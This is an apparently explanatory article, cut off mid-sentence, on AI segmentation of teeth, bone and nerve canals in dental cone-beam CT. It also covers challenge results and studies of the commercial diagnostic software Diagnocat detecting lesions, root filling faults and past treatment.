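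## Outlining teeth, bone and nerve canals in cone-beam CT

To outline the structures in a CBCT scan, a program gives every voxel a label, such as "lower jaw", "tooth 46" or "left nerve canal". Most programs use a U-Net, a type of neural network that turns a block of grey values into a block of labels of the same size. nnU-Net, a free software framework, automatically sets up and trains a U-Net for a given collection of scans. An nnU-Net program won ToothFairy2, a 2024 dental segmentation competition, and *Scaling nnU-Net for CBCT Segmentation* (Isensee, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built.

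### From grey values to labelled structures

Engineers normally begin by resampling all scans to one voxel size, because a network works in voxels, not millimetres. The ToothFairy2 scans already had 0.3 mm voxels and needed no resampling. The program then limits the grey values to a fixed range, subtracts 811 and divides by 1,001 to put them on a scale that suits the network.

Larger voxels save memory but can erase thin structures. LaBella, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Phase Automated Segmentation of Dental Structures in CBCT*, converted their scans to 0.6 mm voxels. At that size, their network missed the lingual canal, a tiny channel in the lower jaw, entirely, and the canal's Dice score (overlap with the reference outline) was 0. They then trained a second network on a cropped region at 0.3 mm, and the score rose to 0.68.

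A typical ToothFairy2 scan has about 22 million voxels, and a network's intermediate results take up many times more memory than the scan. Programs therefore cut the scan into overlapping patches. Neighbouring teeth look alike, so a patch must include much of the dental arch for the network to number the teeth correctly. The winning team enlarged the patches from 112 × 224 × 256 voxels to 160 × 320 × 320, which covers most of a scan.

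Each patch first goes through the U-Net's contracting path. At every position, the network multiplies the values in a small neighbourhood by learned weights and adds up the results, an operation called convolution. Different sets of weights respond to different patterns, such as an edge or a corner. After several convolutions, the network halves the resolution and repeats the process. In the winning program, repeated halving shrinks the patch to a grid of 5 × 5 × 5 positions, each covering a block of about 10 × 19 × 19 mm. This coarse grid can represent that a region contains a lower molar, but not exactly where the molar's surface is.

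The expanding path doubles the resolution at each step until the grid is back to its original size. Each step also has a skip connection that copies in the detailed results from the contracting stage with the same resolution, so the network can combine coarse information (a molar is here) with fine information (an edge runs through these voxels).

For each voxel i, the last layer produces a score z for every class c, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

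p(i,c) = exp(z(i,c)) / Σₖ exp(z(i,k))

During training, the loss compares these probabilities with the expert's labels. Let g(i,c) be 1 if the expert gave voxel i the label c, and 0 otherwise. With C classes and N voxels, the usual loss is the sum of two terms:

Dice loss = 1 − (1/C) · Σ_c [2 · Σᵢ p(i,c) · g(i,c) / (Σᵢ p(i,c) + Σᵢ g(i,c))]

Cross-entropy = −(1/N) · Σᵢ Σ_c g(i,c) · log p(i,c)

Cross-entropy penalises a low probability for the correct label at each voxel and averages over all voxels, so small structures have little influence on it. In the scans that LaBella and colleagues used, the main nerve canal on one side of the lower jaw had a volume of about 410 mm³, or roughly 0.07% of a typical scan. A network could leave it out with almost no increase in the loss. The Dice loss scores each structure separately, so missing the canal increases the loss as much as missing the jaw does.

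To process a new scan, the program runs the network on every patch, averages the probabilities where patches overlap and gives each voxel its most probable label. The winning team also averaged the outputs of two separately trained networks. Finally, the program deletes fragments below a size limit that differs for each structure. Most of these fragments are noise, but in one test scan this step deleted a real implant.

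The winning program outlines and numbers the teeth at the same time, because its network treats each tooth number as a separate class. This design doesn't force a tooth to be a single object, so the network can give the two halves of a molar different numbers. Isensee and colleagues also tried finding each tooth as an object first and numbering it afterwards, but after they had deleted small fragments, this was no better than the simpler method.

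Telling left from right mattered more. nnU-Net normally mirrors scans to add variety to the training data. A mirrored tooth 46 (lower right) looks like tooth 36 (lower left) but keeps the label 46, which makes it harder for the network to learn to distinguish the two. When the team switched off left–right mirroring, the Dice score on the 63 training scans with the widest field of view rose from 0.745 to 0.908.

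### Results of the ToothFairy challenges

The University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy and Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands organise the ToothFairy challenges. The first, in 2023, covered only the nerve canal. *Multi-Structure Segmentation in CBCT Volumes* (Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the second, which had 530 volumes and 42 classes. The 480 training scans came from one centre in Modena. The 50 test scans, which the organisers kept hidden, were taken at the Dutch hospital on a different make of scanner, so this was an external validation. Twenty-six teams took part, and the top three all used nnU-Net.

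| Mean Dice score on the test scans | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.915 |
| Jawbones | 0.931 | 0.946 | 0.956 |
| Nerve canals | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.898 |
| Maxillary sinuses | 0.891 | 0.813 | 0.837 |
| Crowns, bridges and implants | 0.896 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| All 42 classes | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.911 |

The maxillary sinuses, the air spaces above the upper back teeth, are large and easy to see, but few training scans included them. Teeth and restorations make up 35 of the 42 classes, so the overall ranking mostly reflects performance on teeth, and the overall winner ranked only sixth on jawbones.

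Two features of the scoring probably make the results look better than they are. If a structure is absent from both the scan and the output, the program gets a Dice score of 1, so correctly leaving out a missing tooth raises the average. Also, nnU-Net models produced the first drafts of the reference outlines, and one expert per scan then corrected them. Any errors the expert overlooked would favour programs built with nnU-Net.

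Bolelli and colleagues later scored tooth-finding and numbering separately. The winning program had an F1 score of 0.991 for finding teeth and 0.980 for both finding and numbering them correctly. The fifteenth-place program scored 0.961 and 0.929. Numbering is therefore a separate source of error, even where the outlines are good.

The 2025 challenge used a harder set of labels. University of Modena and Reggio Emilia's *ToothFairy3* dataset has 532 volumes and 77 classes, including the pulp (the soft tissue inside each tooth) and several tiny canals. It also adds 52 scans from another scanner. In the official results, ToothFairy3's *Challenge Winners*, the team TAIR-Lab came first with a Dice score of 0.84 and a run time of 41 seconds. The most accurate program, by Black_Myth, scored 0.85 but took 90 seconds and came third, because the *Ranking* rules also count speed. These scores are not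 comparable with those from 2024, since small structures tend to have lower Dice scores.

LaBella and colleagues came fifth. Before the challenge, they trained and tested their program by five-fold cross-validation, dividing 63 scans into five groups and testing on each group after training on the other four. The table gives the range over the five groups and the mean calculated from them.

| Structure | Lowest Dice | Highest Dice | Mean |
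|---|---|---|---|
| Lower jaw | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Tooth pulp | 0.772 | 0.812 | 0.787 |
| Right nerve canal | 0.704 | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Upper right wisdom tooth (18) | 0.754 | 0.956 | 0.888 |
| Upper left wisdom tooth (28) | 0.718 | 0.964 | 0.896 |
| Lower left wisdom tooth (38) | 0.927 | 0.956 | 0.944 |
| Lower right wisdom tooth (48) | 0.783 | 0.967 | 0.865 |

Scores are unstable for three of the four wisdom teeth and some other back teeth. The lower right second molar's score, for example, ranged from 0.728 to 0.948. Only 26 of the 63 scans contained tooth 18, or about five per test group, so a single misnumbered tooth can lower a group's score considerably. The program's overall Dice score was 0.87 on the challenge's validation scans and 0.78 in the final test.

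Son, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Contrastive Pretraining of CBCT and IOS for Enhanced Tooth Segmentation*, found a similar drop. They pretrained their network on unlabelled CBCT and intraoral scans of 3,867 patients, then trained it on labelled scans. Its Dice score for teeth was 93.4% on ToothFairy2 scans and 88.9% on scans from an outside collection, where the next best program scored 79.1%.

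The 2026 competitions have moved on to other problems. The *ToothFairy4* dataset from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia pairs 625 cases with written clinical reports and is meant for training software to draft them. A separate challenge, STS 2026, focuses on scans with metal artefacts.

### Accuracy and time in published reviews

Iacob, Verdecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of automated segmentation of maxillofacial structures in cone-beam computed tomography images*, reviewed 31 studies of jawbone segmentation with 11,432 scans in total. Dice scores ranged from 0.734 to 0.998. According to the abstract, scores frequently exceeded 0.98, but in the review's table only four of the 31 studies reached that level for any structure. All the studies were retrospective and most used scans from a single centre.

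Automated programs save a lot of time. In one study that Iacob and colleagues cite, a program needed 17 seconds for a scan that took radiologists 147 to 160 minutes. In another, the program needed 15 seconds, compared with 13 to 18 minutes for manual refinement. A dentist who has to correct the program's outline by hand will therefore save much less time than the first comparison suggests. Few studies measured time, and the reviewers consider this evidence to be of low certainty.

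Park, Hamimi and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten studies of the maxillary sinus in *Comparisons of artificial intelligence automated segmentation techniques to manual segmentation techniques* and concluded that programs were faster than manual outlining and more than 90% accurate. But they included only sinuses without disease or artefacts. Surgeons often need an outline because the sinus is diseased or because they plan an implant beneath it, next to existing metal, so these results may not apply to their patients.

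There is less evidence on commercial products, and some of it is out of date. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning Dental Implant Procedures*, a systematic review, includes a 2021 test in which Diagnocat detected 72.2% of nerve canals and 95.3% of the gaps left by missing teeth. Its bone height measurements did not differ significantly from manual ones, but its bone thickness measurements did. The software has probably changed since, so these figures are a poor guide to the current version.

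### Errors that show on screen and errors that look plausible

Most viewers display the result as a three-dimensional model with each structure in its own colour, which makes large errors easy to see. In one ToothFairy2 test scan, the second- and third-placed programs labelled part of the lower right second molar (47) as a wisdom tooth (48), so a single tooth would appear in two colours. It is also easy to spot when one label spreads across two teeth.

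A small leak between touching teeth is less obvious. Where two crowns meet, the gap can be narrower than a voxel, and the grey values then show no clear border. The network has to estimate the border from typical tooth shapes learned in training. The resulting surface is usually smooth and looks right even if it cuts a few tenths of a millimetre into the neighbouring tooth.

Metal causes both types of error. If the program labels a streak as part of a tooth, the model may show a spike or a detached fragment. But if a streak hides part of the root, the program can fill in a normal-looking root surface in the wrong place. Isensee and colleagues found that crowns were often the cause of split or misnumbered teeth, and the program of LaBella and colleagues sometimes labelled an implant as a root. Extra training can help. The third-placed ToothFairy2 team retrained its network on scans with crowns,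 bridges and implants, using a loss that penalised false positives more heavily. Its boundary error for these structures was less than half that of the two teams ranked above it.

When teeth have drifted into a gap and the program misnumbers them, the model still looks normal because the teeth appear in the expected order. The dentist can catch the error only by comparing the numbers with the patient's records or mouth. A left-right swap is easier to spot because the number belongs on the other side of the jaw.

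Impacted teeth, which are stuck in the bone, can lie sideways or upside down. They are difficult to outline because the network was trained on few examples of any particular position. A shortened root is harder to notice than a tooth missing entirely from the outline, which is obvious to a dentist who knows the tooth is there. Combining several networks can also shorten roots in the outline. LaBella and colleagues noticed that a small root tip sometimes disappeared from the combined outline because only one of their five networks had detected it.

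Thin bone is hard to outline because a plate less than 1 mm thick spans only two or three voxels, and those at its edges mix bone with soft tissue or root. In one study reviewed by Iacob and colleagues, the Dice score for the upper jaw was 0.956 for the spongy inner bone but 0.861 for the dense outer layer. Part of this gap arises because the same boundary error lowers the Dice score more for a thin structure. A program can draw a hole in the bone over a root where there is none, or close a real one, and the viewer cannot tell from the 3D model alone whether the hole or smooth surface is real. A false smooth surface could lead an orthodontist to move a root into an area without bone.

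Volume measurements can hide such errors. In *Assessment of hard tissue changes after horizontal guided bone regeneration*, the program's outlines of the lower jaw had an average volume of 20.22 cm³, against 20.14 cm³ for the reference, but the 95th-percentile distance between the surfaces was 0.62 mm. The volumes nearly matched because bone wrongly included in some places largely offset bone missed in others.

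A gap in the outlined nerve canal is an easy error to see. The canal's walls are faint in some jaws, and the program may leave out several millimetres of it. Bolelli and colleagues saw many such gaps, as well as canals drawn along the wrong path. The programs also drew canals with a more even width than the experts did. Dentists expect to see a smooth, unbroken tube, so they are less likely to notice a canal drawn 1 mm too low than one with a gap, although the misplaced canal may be more dangerous.

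An outline that misses a branch of the nerve canal looks equally plausible. *A customised 3D U-Net model for bifid mandibular canal segmentation and detection* reports a Dice score of about 0.91 for the main canal but 0.77 for canals that split in two. The program found only 70% of the voxels in the split canals. Most deviations were near the fork and the front of the canal, where the nerve may loop forward before it leaves the bone.

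To find these errors, the dentist has to view the outline over the original grey-scale slices that run at right angles to the canal or root. Even then, metal or movement may have blurred the true edge.

### The nerve canal and the 2 mm safety margin

Reported rates of nerve injury after implant surgery in the lower jaw range from under 1% to 24%, with one study at 43.5%, according to *Inferior alveolar nerve damage related to dental implant placement*. To reduce the risk, planners leave a margin of bone between the implant and the nerve canal. The planning software coDiagnostiX uses a safety distance of 2 mm, according to *Accuracy Analysis of Computer-Assisted and Guided Dental Implantology*.

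The 95th-percentile surface distance in ToothFairy2 is the best measure of how much of this margin errors in the outline use up. For the canal, the top five programs averaged 1.5 to 2.0, but Bolelli and colleagues give no unit. Across all structures, the winner's distances have a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 106, which is possible only if at least one distance exceeded 600. If the unit were millimetres, that distance would be more than 60 cm, far larger than the scan, so the unit is probably the 0.3 mm voxel. The canal error would then be about 0.45 to 0.6 mm, or roughly a quarter of the margin. If the unit is millimetres, the error would use up most or all of the margin.

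Some patients had errors larger than the average of about 0.5 mm. The winner's canal error had a mean of 0.48 mm and a standard deviation of 0.61 mm, so at least one canal was off by more than 1.2 mm. The 95th percentile also excludes the worst 5% of the surface, which on a 60 mm canal could be a 3 mm stretch, nearly the width of an implant.

Other errors also reduce the same margin. CBCT distance measurements are accurate to within about 0.5 mm and can be less accurate near metal, according to *Measurement accuracy of dental cone-beam computed tomography for assessing submillimeter distances*. The implant also never ends up exactly where planned, even when a printed guide directs the drill. In *The application of plotted surgical guides for pilot-guided and full-guided implant insertion*, dental students using full guidance on models missed the planned position by just under 1 mm on average.

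If the outline is off by 0.5 mm, the measurement by 0.5 mm and the drill by 1 mm, all towards the nerve, the errors use up the entire 2 mm margin. This case is pessimistic, because independent errors rarely all point the same way. Their typical combined size is the square root of 0.5² + 0.5² + 1², or about 1.2 mm. That leaves about 0.8 mm, which is not enough for an outline that is off by more than 1 mm. A good outline also does not protect against bad placement. In the coDiagnostiX study, also on models, four implants went more than 2 mm deeper than planned, including one placed by an experienced implantologist.

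The direction of the error also matters. An outline placed too high leads to a shorter implant than the bone allows, whereas one placed too low makes the bone above the nerve look thicker than it is. Dice scores and surface distances do not distinguish between these errors. The colour maps in the study of split canals show any deviation under 1 mm as optimal overlap, although 1 mm towards the nerve is half the safety margin.

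## Detecting disease and past treatment in cone-beam CT

After a program outlines and numbers the teeth in a CBCT volume, further networks check each tooth for signs of disease and past treatment, such as root fillings and crowns. Most of the published evidence on commercial products concerns Diagnocat. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation* (Howait and Al-Habib, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of AI and periapical lesions on CBCT. Four used Diagnocat, one used another commercial product, and the other 13 tested programs that research groups had built.

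### From a volume to a yes or no

Diagnocat computes a separate score for each finding on each tooth. A tooth can have a crown, a root filling and a lesion at the same time, so its scores, unlike the probabilities in segmentation, need not add up to 1. Networks that look for several findings at once usually pass each raw score z through the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.50, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12.

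An operating threshold turns each score into a yes or no, but published studies disagree about who sets it. In *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings* (2026), Al Fartousi, Buscot and Gernhardt say the manufacturer fixed the threshold at 0.50. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software in Intraoral, Panoramic, and CBCT Imaging* (2026), Czyż, Różyło-Kalinowska and colleagues say the manufacturer did not recommend a threshold when they asked. According to them, the software reports a probability and leaves the classification to the user, so they chose 50% themselves. If they are right, the published error rates depend partly on the threshold the researchers chose, and would not apply to a dentist who takes a second look at every score above 30%.

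A blank in an automated report can mean that the software did not assess the tooth, rather than that the tooth is healthy. Czyż and colleagues compared Diagnocat with one radiology expert on 45 examinations, 15 of them CBCT scans. The software made no entry at 23 places that the expert had charted, ten of them on CBCT. The expert had recorded an abnormality or a missing tooth at 22 of the 23.

### Root-filled teeth at a practice in Karlsruhe

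Al Fartousi and colleagues took their scans from the archive of a private practice in Karlsruhe, Germany. Dentists had ordered them for implant planning, for surgery or to re-examine an old root canal treatment, and every scan contained at least one root-filled tooth. The investigators excluded scans in which movement or metal hid the root tips, so the results don't cover the worst images. The sample had 358 root-filled teeth in 167 scans, one scan per patient, with voxels 0.125 or 0.16 mm wide.

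Two dentists and a professor set the reference standard before the investigators uploaded the scans to Diagnocat. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.50.

| Finding | Affected teeth found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periapical lesion | 158 of 258 | 5 of 100 | 61.2% | 95.0% |
| Missed canal | 55 of 79 | 1 of 279 | 69.6% | 99.6% |
| Root filling too short | 114 of 154 | 26 of 204 | 74.0% | 87.3% |
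| Root filling too long | 42 of 61 | 27 of 297 | 68.9% | 90.9% |
| Gaps in the root filling | 59 of 99 | 56 of 259 | 59.6% | 78.4% |
| Root tip removed by surgery | 8 of 30 | 0 of 328 | 26.7% | 100% |
| Crown | 199 of 210 | 29 of 148 | 94.8% | 80.4% |

When the software flagged a missed canal, it was almost always right, but about half of its flags for gaps in the root filling were wrong. It raised few false alarms about lesions but missed 100 of the 258.

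The software missed mostly small lesions. Sensitivity was 33.6% for the 110 lesions under 1 mm, 81.4% for the 113 between 1 and 3 mm, and 91.7% for the 24 between 3 and 5 mm. It dropped to 63.6% for lesions of 5 mm or more, but this was seven of only 11 lesions, so the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. Al Fartousi and colleagues suspect that these very large dark areas extended beyond the spot the labels marked. A dentist who scrolls through the slices would probably notice a lesion of that size, but one who reads only the report might not.

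*Detection of Periapical Lesions Using Artificial Intelligence* (Aloufi, 2026) describes a similar pattern in another research group's network, which in a test missed about half of the lesions between 0.5 and 1 mm but found 90.4% of the larger ones. Al Fartousi and colleagues attribute the limit of about 1 mm mainly to CBCT, whose voxels blur such small lesions. Blurring can't be the full explanation, since the two dentists marked these lesions on the same scans. Either the images contained enough information for a trained reader, or some of the marks were not real lesions.

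Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.07 raised sensitivity for lesions only from 64.7% to 70.5%, with a specificity of 93.0% at the lower threshold. Most of the missed lesions had scores close to zero, so no reasonable threshold would have caught them.

Detection of missed canals depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.50, the software found 55 of the 79 affected teeth, with one false alarm. At 0.09, the value tuned on these same teeth, it found 77 (97.5%), but false alarms rose to 32. At 0.30, it found 66, with three false alarms. The 0.30 result is more trustworthy than the 0.09 result because the investigators had chosen that threshold in advance, and it suggests that 0.50 is too high for detecting missed canals.

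Lowering the threshold helped less with other findings. At a threshold of 0.16, the software detected 83.3% of surgical root-tip removals, but about four in five of its flags were wrong.

In the calibration results, Diagnocat's scores for lesions were far too low on average, but about 97% of the teeth that scored 0.70 or more did have a lesion. This is partly because 72% of all the teeth were diseased. In a similar group of patients, a high score is good evidence of a lesion, but a low score does little to rule one out. Al Fartousi and colleagues therefore consider the software more useful for confirming established lesions than for finding early ones.

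Net benefit also favours its use for missed canals. If a dentist is willing to re-examine five teeth to find one missed canal, the counts above give a net benefit of 153 per 1,000 teeth at a threshold of 0.50 and 193 at 0.09, compared with 26 for re-examining every tooth. For lesions, re-examining every tooth was usually better.

These figures exclude 25 of the original 383 root-filled teeth, which Diagnocat did not recognise as teeth. In ten patients it recognised none of the root-filled teeth, so the analysis excluded these patients. Most of the 25 teeth came from scans of good or very good quality, so poor images were not the main cause. A large majority had full crowns, which suggests that the crowns interfered with recognition.

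Diagnocat gave no usable output for five further findings. It gave all 358 teeth a score of zero for lesions on the side of a root rather than at the tip. It had no category for internal resorption (five teeth), external resorption (14 teeth, where the root dissolves from the outside), fillings placed in the root tip during surgery (16 teeth) or broken instrument fragments (one tooth). Resorption matters most of these because it can mean the dentist should extract the tooth instead of repeating the root canal treatment.

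### Three studies of one product

Two other studies of Diagnocat reported very different error rates for periapical lesions. In a doctoral thesis at King's College London, *Comparative Study of the Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Platform*, Allihaibi (2025) tested it on 134 molars before and after root canal treatment, with expert consensus as the reference standard. In *Periapical Lesions in Panoramic Radiography and CBCT Imaging*, Kazimierczak, Wajer and colleagues (2024) tested it on all 1,223 teeth of 49 patients at a private dental centre in Poland, with a reference standard agreed by an orthodontist and a radiologist. The lesion counts for Allihaibi's molars were calculated from the published percentages.

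| | Al Fartousi and colleagues | Allihaibi, before treatment | Allihaibi, after treatment | Kazimierczak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth | 358, all root-filled | 134 molars | The same molars, root-filled | 1,223, all types |
| Teeth with a lesion | 258 (72%) | 65 (49%) | 44 (33%) | About 27 (2%) |
| Sensitivity | 61.2% | 93.9% | 88.6% | 77.8% |
| Specificity | 95.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
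| Positive predictive value | 96.9% | 71.8% | 54.2% | 91.3% |

Chance explains part of the disagreement. The Polish study's sensitivity of 77.8% fits 21 of 27 lesions, although its table lists 26 lesions and its text mentions only four misses. With 27 lesions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 59% to 89%, so the result is compatible with the 61.2% from Karlsruhe. The sensitivity in Allihaibi's molars is too high, and the gap in specificity too large, for chance to explain.

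Newer software does not seem to be the reason. Al Fartousi and colleagues used version 1.0. Allihaibi tested versions 1.0 and 2.0 on 268 CBCT scans and found no improvement in the newer one. In a small pilot of the December 2025 version, Czyż and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 84% for disease at the root tip, but only 53% of the flags were correct. Version numbers are also only a rough guide, because the software is a cloud service that the manufacturer can update at any time.

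**Tooth type.** In the study by Al Fartousi and colleagues, sensitivity was also higher for molars (72.0%) than for premolars (48.8%) or front teeth (52.3%). This explains about a third of the gap between their overall sensitivity and Allihaibi's result before treatment. Diagnocat also did poorly on front teeth in the thesis. Among 116 front teeth that dentists had referred for surgery at the root tip, it found disease on CBCT in only 57.5%, although microscopic examination of the tissue confirmed it. This is stronger evidence of real misses than any comparison with human readers, but it comes from patients with disease serious enough for surgery.

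Molars also have more chances of a false alarm because they have several roots. For the molars in Allihaibi's study, specificity was 79.9% per root but 65.2% per tooth, according to Howait and Al-Habib. But specificity for the Karlsruhe molars was 94.4%, so the number of roots alone can't explain the low figure in London.

The two studies' results are much closer when lesions of the same size are compared. Aloufi reports that Diagnocat found 64.9% of lesions under 3 mm, 96.8% of those from 3 to 5 mm and 92.9% of larger ones in the London molars. In Karlsruhe, it found about 58% of lesions under 3 mm and 91.7% of those from 3 to 5 mm, but 86% of the lesions there were under 3 mm, which lowered the overall detection rate. Allihaibi's overall sensitivity of 93.9% is possible only if small lesions were rare in that sample or if the figures by size count roots instead of teeth.

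**Root fillings.** The software's positive predictive value fell from 71.8% before treatment to 54.2% afterwards. The main cause seems to be that fewer molars had lesions after treatment, probably because many had healed. Aloufi attributes the drop to the root fillings, whose artefacts could cause false positives, but the software flagged healthy molars at nearly the same rate before treatment (24 of 69, or 35%) as afterwards (33 of 90, or 37%). If 49% of the molars had still had a lesion after treatment, the positive predictive value would have been about 70%.

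Almost half of the flags on treated molars are still wrong. But the filling material itself had little effect on specificity, which fits the high specificity in Karlsruhe, where every tooth had a root filling.

A low threshold could explain the high sensitivity and low specificity in Allihaibi's study, but lowering the threshold to 0.07 in Karlsruhe reduced specificity only to 93.0%. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.864 in Karlsruhe and 0.76 in the London molars, as Howait and Al-Habib report. The software therefore ranked the London teeth less accurately.

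**Reference standard.** The most important difference may be what the readers counted as a lesion. A thin ligament surrounds each root and appears on a scan as a dark line, which can widen slightly without infection. Kazimierczak, Wajer and colleagues cite a study in which 20% of teeth with living pulp, the soft tissue inside the tooth, had a widened line on CBCT. In one of their own cases, Diagnocat reported a widened line where the readers saw a lesion.

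The Karlsruhe readers counted very slight changes as lesions. The smallest measured 0.10 mm, less than the width of one voxel. The Polish scans, with slices 0.3 mm thick, could hardly have shown changes that small.

Recounting the Karlsruhe data shows how much this matters. If the readers had considered every change under 1 mm normal, the 110 teeth with such changes would have counted as healthy, and the 37 of them that Diagnocat flagged would have been false alarms. Sensitivity would have risen from 61% to 82% (121 of 148 lesions), and specificity would have fallen from 95% to 80% (168 of 210 healthy teeth). Both figures would have been much closer to Allihaibi's, with no change in the software's output.

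The remaining gap in specificity probably depends on which teeth without lesions each study included. Most of the 1,223 teeth in the Polish study had no lesion and no particular reason to have one, so a specificity of 99.8% is unsurprising. Molars that need root canal treatment often have an inflamed or dead pulp, and the bone at their root tips may look slightly abnormal even when the experts see no lesion.

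For these reasons, it is unwise to quote any of the three results as the product's accuracy. The specificity from the Polish study is the closest guide for a whole-mouth scan with few suspected problems. Allihaibi's results are more relevant to a painful molar, and they suggest many false alarms.

### Other programs for lesions at the root tip

Howait and Al-Habib pooled the seven studies that allowed a complete count of correct and incorrect results. Pooled sensitivity was 88.2% and specificity 85.1%, but they would expect a new study to find a sensitivity between 51% and 98% and a specificity between 46% and 97%. The Karlsruhe and London results differ, but both fit within these ranges. Howait and Al-Habib ended their search in December 2025, before the Karlsruhe study came out. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, mainly because many studies used hand-picked scans with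 an unusually high share of lesions.

Only one research group in the review had tested a newly developed program on patients from several outside centres. Its network, PAL-Net, had a sensitivity of 97.2% on the group's own test set and between 87.7% and 94.0% at three other centres. This drop is smaller than the differences between the Diagnocat studies. PAL-Net also performed better on small lesions. Aloufi reports an accuracy of 87% for lesions under 1.2 mm³, the volume of a sphere about 1.3 mm across, and over 98% for lesions above 2.45 mm³.

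Programs that analysed single slices did worst. Two groups trained such programs on the same public collection of small lesions and reached sensitivities of only 58.0% and 64.5%. A slice through the edge of a lesion can look like normal bone, and these programs are given each slice without the neighbouring ones. The small size of the lesions may also have contributed.

In a more realistic mix of patients, a network with good average accuracy can still raise more false flags than correct ones. In the test Aloufi describes, which included lesions as small as 0.5 mm, the network had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 84.3%. The sample had 2,947 teeth, 300 of them with a lesion, so these rates correspond to about 260 correct flags and 416 false ones. A dentist would have to dismiss about three flags for every two that were right.

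Programs are better at finding lesions than at outlining them. The pooled Dice score for lesion outlines was 0.70, lower than the scores for teeth and bone in the same studies. This is partly because lesions are small and have blurred edges, but automatic outlines are still a doubtful basis for judging whether a lesion has shrunk since the last scan.

### Fillings, crowns and complete dental charts

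Past treatment is generally easier to detect than disease because metal and filling material stand out from the tooth. *AI-Based Detection of Dental Features on CBCT* (December 2025) tested the Diagnocat software on 147 consecutive scans from a Polish clinic. Two experienced readers charted missing teeth, fillings, root fillings, crowns, artificial teeth in bridges, orthodontic appliances and implants at all 32 tooth positions. The investigators uploaded the scans within 11 days so that the software would not change during the test.

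At the tooth level, sensitivity was 99.3% for missing teeth, 99.0% for root fillings and 98.6% for crowns, and specificity was above 98.5% for every feature. The software's findings differed from the readers' only 56 times across 4,704 tooth positions. In 23 cases, the software reported a filling that the readers did not see, and in another 12 it missed an orthodontic appliance.

Of the 147 patients, 121 (82.3%, 95% confidence interval 76.2% to 88.4%) had an error-free chart. Of the other 26, 17 had one error and nine had two or more. The share of error-free charts was higher than the roughly 68% expected if the 56 errors had fallen at random, because the errors clustered in a few patients.

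Errors were also more common on teeth with more than one finding. The software missed 0.31% of fillings when the filling was the only finding on the tooth, but 2.29% when the tooth had other findings. On teeth with both a filling and an orthodontic appliance, it missed the filling eight times and the appliance three times. The patients had a mean age of 34.5 years, and older patients with more dental work would probably have fewer perfect charts. The test also left out disease, and a report that included lesions and decay would be error-free less often.

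Such figures depend strongly on the sample. Specificity for crowns, for example, was above 99% in the Polish study but 80.4% in the Karlsruhe study, although both used version 1.0. Most tooth positions in the Polish study had no crown and little else that looked like one. The Karlsruhe teeth all had root fillings, and dentists often rebuild such teeth with large fillings, which are easier to mistake for crowns.

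In the pilot by Czyż and colleagues, Diagnocat also had difficulty with missing teeth, charting only 60 of 87 on CBCT. Missing teeth tend to occur in groups, and one patient accounted for 11, so failures in a few scans could explain much of the difference. The figure may slightly overstate the software's accuracy, because the investigators initially left those 11 teeth out of the reference standard and added them when they already had access to the software's results. Without them, the count was 49 of 76.

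Judging the quality of a root filling is harder than detecting one. *Endodontic Treatment Outcomes in Cone Beam Computed Tomography Images* (Kazimierczak, Kazimierczak and colleagues, 2024) tested Diagnocat on scans of 55 patients. The software identified every root filling. It found 86.7% of those that were too short and all that were too long, but only 66.7% of those with gaps. The percentages imply a sample of just 44 root-filled teeth. In Karlsruhe, with eight times as many root-filled teeth, the software did worse on all three problems, and gaps were again the hardest to find.

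Gaps are thin and dark, and they sit inside the dense material that causes streaks. A dark streak across a good filling can look like a gap, which may be why the Karlsruhe study had so many false alarms for gaps. The software was better at counting canals, matching the readers' count in 86.0% of the Karlsruhe teeth and coming within one of it in 99.2%.

### Decay, resorption, fractures and cysts

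There is much less evidence on other dental diseases. In the 15 CBCT scans that Czyż and colleagues used, Diagnocat found all the decay and other crown defects that the expert had recorded, but only 34% of its flags were correct. The study grouped decay with tooth wear and other defects, so the result for decay alone is unknown. Metal artefacts can look like decay, so a dentist would normally check a flag for decay in the mouth or on a bitewing before drilling. For bone loss around the teeth, three in four flags were wrong, but the expert had recorded only six cases.

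Research programs can detect external root resorption on CBCT, with accuracies between 81% and 97% in studies cited by Al Fartousi and colleagues, but the Diagnocat version that the group tested does not include these programs. The reference standard is also less reliable for resorption than for other findings. Resorption accounted for eight of the 11 disagreements between the two Karlsruhe readers, although only 19 teeth had it. A program trained on one reader's labels could therefore appear wrong when another reader scores it.

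Root fractures are particularly hard to detect because the crack may be narrower than a voxel, and streaks from a root filling or metal post can look like a crack. Czyż and colleagues included fractures in their list of findings but had too few cases to judge how well the software detected them.

Periapical lesions can be granulomas, which are inflamed tissue, or cysts, which are sacs lined with cells. Howait and Al-Habib describe a program that distinguished the two with 94.1% accuracy. Another program made no errors in identifying lesion types in 96 scans. Every case in both tests had a lesion, so the programs only had to classify it. The results don't show whether either program would detect a cyst on a scan ordered for another reason. Cysts and tumours elsewhere in the jaw may also be missing from the software's list of findings.

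## Reading two-dimensional dental radiographs

Dentists routinely look for decay between teeth on bitewings and for disease at the root tip on periapical or panoramic radiographs. These flat images give software less information than a CBCT volume does. In a volume, a network can compare a dark spot with the neighboring slices, whereas a radiograph has only one value for everything between the X-ray source and a given point on the sensor.

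### Overlapping anatomy, boxes and outlines

The Beer–Lambert law explains why some lesions are almost invisible on a radiograph. If a lesion has replaced bone over a depth d along the beam, the sum of μ along that line falls by

Δ = (μ_bone − μ_lesion) · d

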